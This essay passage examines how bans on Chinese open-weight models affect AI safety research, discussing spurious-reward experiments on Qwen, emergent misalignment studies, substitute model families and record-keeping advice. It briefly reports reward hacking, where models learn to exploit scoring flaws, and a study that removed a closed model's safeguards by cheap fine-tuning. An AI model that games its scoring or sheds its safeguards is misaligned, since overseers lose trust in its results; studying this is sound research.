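A researcher who can't use a Chinese model may lose the subject of a study, or only a convenient tool that another model could replace. Most of the evidence comes from individual studies and from experiments that compare model families, and little comes from laboratories describing how a ban affected them.

### What a laboratory loses

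The restrictions do the most serious harm to safety research when they block access to a model that has no substitute. Casademunt and colleagues, for example, needed a model whose developer had trained it to deny facts it had learned. A rule that covers weights and has no research exception would stop such a study, but few studies need a model like this.

Redoing baselines on another model takes time and computing power. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, for example, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for emergent misalignment, fine-tuning each one on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of these, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers. Replacing one of the eight models would mean fine-tuning 25 new versions and scoring each on up to 3,202 test items. A large laboratory could afford that, but it might use up a student's computing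 budget.

Researchers covered by a ban on weights can't reproduce some published results. Dunivin notes that researchers can archive open weights and run them again later, which is hard to do with a model that only its developer controls. Researchers under a ban lose that advantage. They could still repeat a Qwen experiment on Llama, but if the result differed, they couldn't tell whether the original result was wrong or the two models behave differently.

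A ban on research also doesn't stop people from using the models elsewhere. Qwen accounts for most of the derivative models on Hugging Face, and CrowdStrike found the flaws in the code R1 writes by running the model's weights. If university groups can't check such findings, the work falls to government institutes, researchers abroad, security companies and American developers that compete with the Chinese ones.

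Finally, people may avoid lawful work for fear of breaking a rule, though the evidence for this is indirect. Several published summaries of Section 1532 wrongly extend its ban to all Chinese AI, and the University at Buffalo's notice omits the research exception that SUNY told its campuses to create. At the University of Idaho, Ewart gave The Argonaut another reason for the DeepSeek ban: the state requires vendors to certify that the Chinese government doesn't own or operate them, and the university had no such certificate for DeepSeek. That requirement seems a poor fit for downloaded weights, because a researcher who downloads a free file isn't buying from a vendor.

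The most prominent public objections came from companies. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two statements from July 2026, when the administration was reportedly considering limits on Chinese models. In one, a letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies, the Little Tech Association asked officials for continued access to open models from anywhere. It accepted stricter rules for government and critical infrastructure use of models that a company in an adversary country develops, controls or operates remotely. But it argued that those rules shouldn't cover Americans who host or fine-tune public weights, unless some foreign control or data exposure remained.

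Two days later, a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It added that relying on a few closed models creates points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. The second argument applies directly to safety research. The signers had commercial reasons to support open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which were arguing the opposite in Washington that week, had commercial reasons to oppose Chinese ones.

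### Training Qwen on random rewards

Experiments published in June 2025 gave strong reason to doubt that a laboratory could replace Qwen with Llama and get the same results after some extra work. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The program normally gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers tried much worse ways of scoring, including a coin toss, and then tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

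Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, solved 49.4% of the problems before training. It improved under every kind of reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

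The researchers trained ten models. The two versions of OLMo2, from the Allen Institute, improved significantly only when the program rewarded correct answers. Llama models mostly gained little or got worse with random or wrong rewards.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to work through problems by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Even training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%, so the training seems to have strengthened a useful tendency that the model already had.

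They also retested two published training methods that had worked well on Qwen. Both worked on Qwen again but often brought no gain in other model families. A group that used only Qwen could have concluded that the methods worked in general, and a group barred from Qwen could have concluded that they didn't work at all.

### What later studies found

A month later, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offered a less flattering explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. Neither model reproduced any problems from a newer set. Qwen had apparently seen many of the older problems in training, and random rewards may have helped it recall the answers.

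To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Only correct rewards steadily improved performance on them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the same idea in Qwen's layers and proposed that random rewards activate stored answers at the expense of general reasoning. Both studies needed Qwen's weights, so researchers barred from using Qwen couldn't have found out why its results were misleading.

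Other work has made the contrast between model families less clear. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a Llama model also gained from poor rewards, though only on two kinds of logic puzzle. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and concluded that memorized test problems can't fully explain them. They suggest that a strong model gives fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. Alibaba's Qwen team also makes QwQ, so only the Llama results show the effect beyond that developer's models.

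The most detailed challenge comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used OLMo-2, whose developer has published copies saved at many points in training, and tested it on newly generated problems. They compared a copy from the end of the main training stage with one from early in the next stage, which uses more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the earlier copy had written the answers, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. The later copy's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, so a single lucky run could have been very misleading.

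Whether random rewards help may therefore depend on a model's version as well as its family. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, describes the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

These experiments measured mathematics scores, but the same review describes a result more directly relevant to safety. In reward hacking, a model learns to exploit a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning to do this even after researchers had primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not resist. A group that studies reward hacking and has to switch from Qwen to that Llama model might be unable to produce the behavior it wants to study.

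A replacement model could also change the results of research on emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They found that fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in very different ways, so matching the old model's overall rate wouldn't show that the replacement was equivalent. But they trained each model only once on each dataset, and some of the differences come from the training data rather than the underlying model.

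### The available substitutes

The main non-Chinese open-weight families are Llama, Gemma, gpt-oss, Mistral, OLMo and Amazon's Ergo. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, while Ergo was 177 days behind.

By that measure, a laboratory that gives up the best Chinese model loses about 12 weeks of progress. This matters to a group that studies the most capable open models, such as those that can carry out cyberattacks, but much less to one that chose a model with 3 billion weights because it fits on one graphics card.

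Smaller laboratories may have more trouble finding matching sets of models. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* covered all three training stages at three sizes of Qwen3, but at only one size of Llama.

For some questions, OLMo is a better choice than a Chinese model. Its training data is public, so researchers can search it for a test problem instead of inferring from the model's answers whether it has seen the problem. Mao and colleagues' experiment also depended on the copies saved during OLMo's training.

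### What the restrictions protect

Protecting sensitive data is the strongest reason for a restriction. It need not hinder safety research much, since a university can block DeepSeek's app and still allow the downloaded model, as UBC does. Banning the downloaded model too adds little protection for data, though it makes the rule simpler and prevents some mistakes, such as a student using the hosted service while thinking the model is running locally.

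A university has good reason to give up DeepSeek if using it would make the university ineligible for Energy Department grants, since federal funding can matter more than any single model. But giving up DeepSeek protects that funding only because the department made the rule. The risk of losing grants explains why Idaho complied, but it doesn't show that the department was right to include model weights.

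A restriction also reduces a university's exposure to a supplier it can't easily check, which matters more for a coding assistant than for a sealed experiment. But the supplier of another model family may be just as opaque. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

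The last benefit of a restriction is that researchers would study a wider range of models. So many of them use Qwen that a quirk of that family can be mistaken for a general fact about language models, as happened with random rewards. A restriction would push some researchers toward Llama, Gemma or OLMo, and the field could learn from the differences. But Shao and colleagues discovered the random rewards problem by running Qwen alongside other families. Funders and journals could get the same benefit by asking researchers to test a second family, without restricting Qwen.

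### Does restricting access make AI less safe?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to open models can undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects people who lose approved access to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services, or providers outside Western regulation, so that fewer people can check their work.

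A student who can't load Qwen on a monitored university server might run it on a gaming computer at home, which is worse if the project uses confidential data.

Gomes has only indirect evidence for this, none of it about restrictions on research. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that people break such rules, but not that the rules made anyone less safe, since even more people might have used the tools if the tools had been allowed. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite US export controls. But smugglers can make a lot of money from chips, while a researcher who breaks a university's rules mainly risks losing a job.

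The best objection to his general argument is that publishing weights is irreversible, while a government can later relax rules that prove too strict. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make the point about irreversibility in *Beyond the Binary*, and add that users can train the safeguards away, sometimes by accident. They would let developers publish powerful models only after showing that the risks are manageable.

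Gomes observes that fine-tuning can also remove a closed model's safeguards. He cites an experiment in which researchers did this through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can close an account or withdraw a model, whereas Zhipu can't stop people from using GLM-5.3's weights now that they are published.

This objection is persuasive as applied to the decision to publish a dangerous model, but it is a much weaker defense of restrictions on researchers, because the weights are already public when a university bans them.

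University administrators can reply to Gomes that they are responsible for their own data and networks, not for everyone who uses AI. If a ban makes nine out of ten employees stop using DeepSeek's app, the university's exposure probably falls, even if the tenth keeps using it secretly.

Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce some risks, and he expects them to cause less hidden activity if people have a supervised alternative. Texas A&M's separate networks for prohibited technologies could provide that alternative. His argument therefore supports research exceptions better than it supports opposing every restriction.

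### Keeping copies in case access ends

Woodward and Rogoyski write mainly for countries that depend on foreign AI. They advise these countries to keep lawfully obtained weights and enough hardware to run them because, they argue, a government can close a download site as easily as it can cut off a hosted service.

A safety laboratory can follow this advice cheaply for small models, since a Qwen model with 3 billion weights fits on an ordinary disk and runs on one graphics card. Large models need much more hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (chips built for AI) to run Kimi K3, so most university groups couldn't use a stored copy without renting hardware. A stored copy also doesn't help if the university orders everyone to delete it, or if keeping it on a particular server breaks a funder's rule.

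Access could also end if Beijing adopts the limits on foreigners that the House committees say it has considered. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts at the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, who think Beijing might change its policy if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

If China restricted future models, researchers could still reproduce earlier studies with the copies they had, but they would gradually lose the ability to study the models people in China currently use. A laboratory in Europe couldn't rely on closed American models instead. After the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, users abroad didn't regain access to the more widely used of the two models until July 1.

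### What a research group can do now

The easiest precaution is to record where each model came from. The record should include the exact version, the download site and date, the license, and a checksum (a short code computed from the file that shows whether the file has changed). For a derivative model, it should also include the base model and any model that generated training data, in case Section 1651 becomes law. The record also makes the research easier to reproduce, since two versions of a model can respond very differently to the same training, as Mao and colleagues found with OLMo-2.

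A group with several funders should keep a list of which grant or contract paid for each server and disk, so that it can keep DeepSeek's weights off restricted equipment. It can also record who paid for the staff time spent working with them. The group should also check where its backups go, because a nightly backup could copy the weights onto restricted equipment without anyone intending it.

A research group should ask for an exception before its project depends on one, because many policies set no deadline for an answer. Where an exception requires the model to be critical to the project, as at Texas A&M, the group can cite the experiments on random rewards and reward hacking as evidence that using a substitute can change the result. In the request, the group should state which derivative models it plans to make, how it will isolate the machine, and what data it will use. It should get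 any answer from a Pentagon contracting office in writing.

The group should also repeat its most important results on a second model family, as both Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues recommend. A group that has fine-tuned Qwen on ten datasets could start by fine-tuning a Llama or OLMo model of similar size on the two that matter most to its conclusion. It should do this while it can still use Qwen, because if the results differ, it will need both models to find out why.
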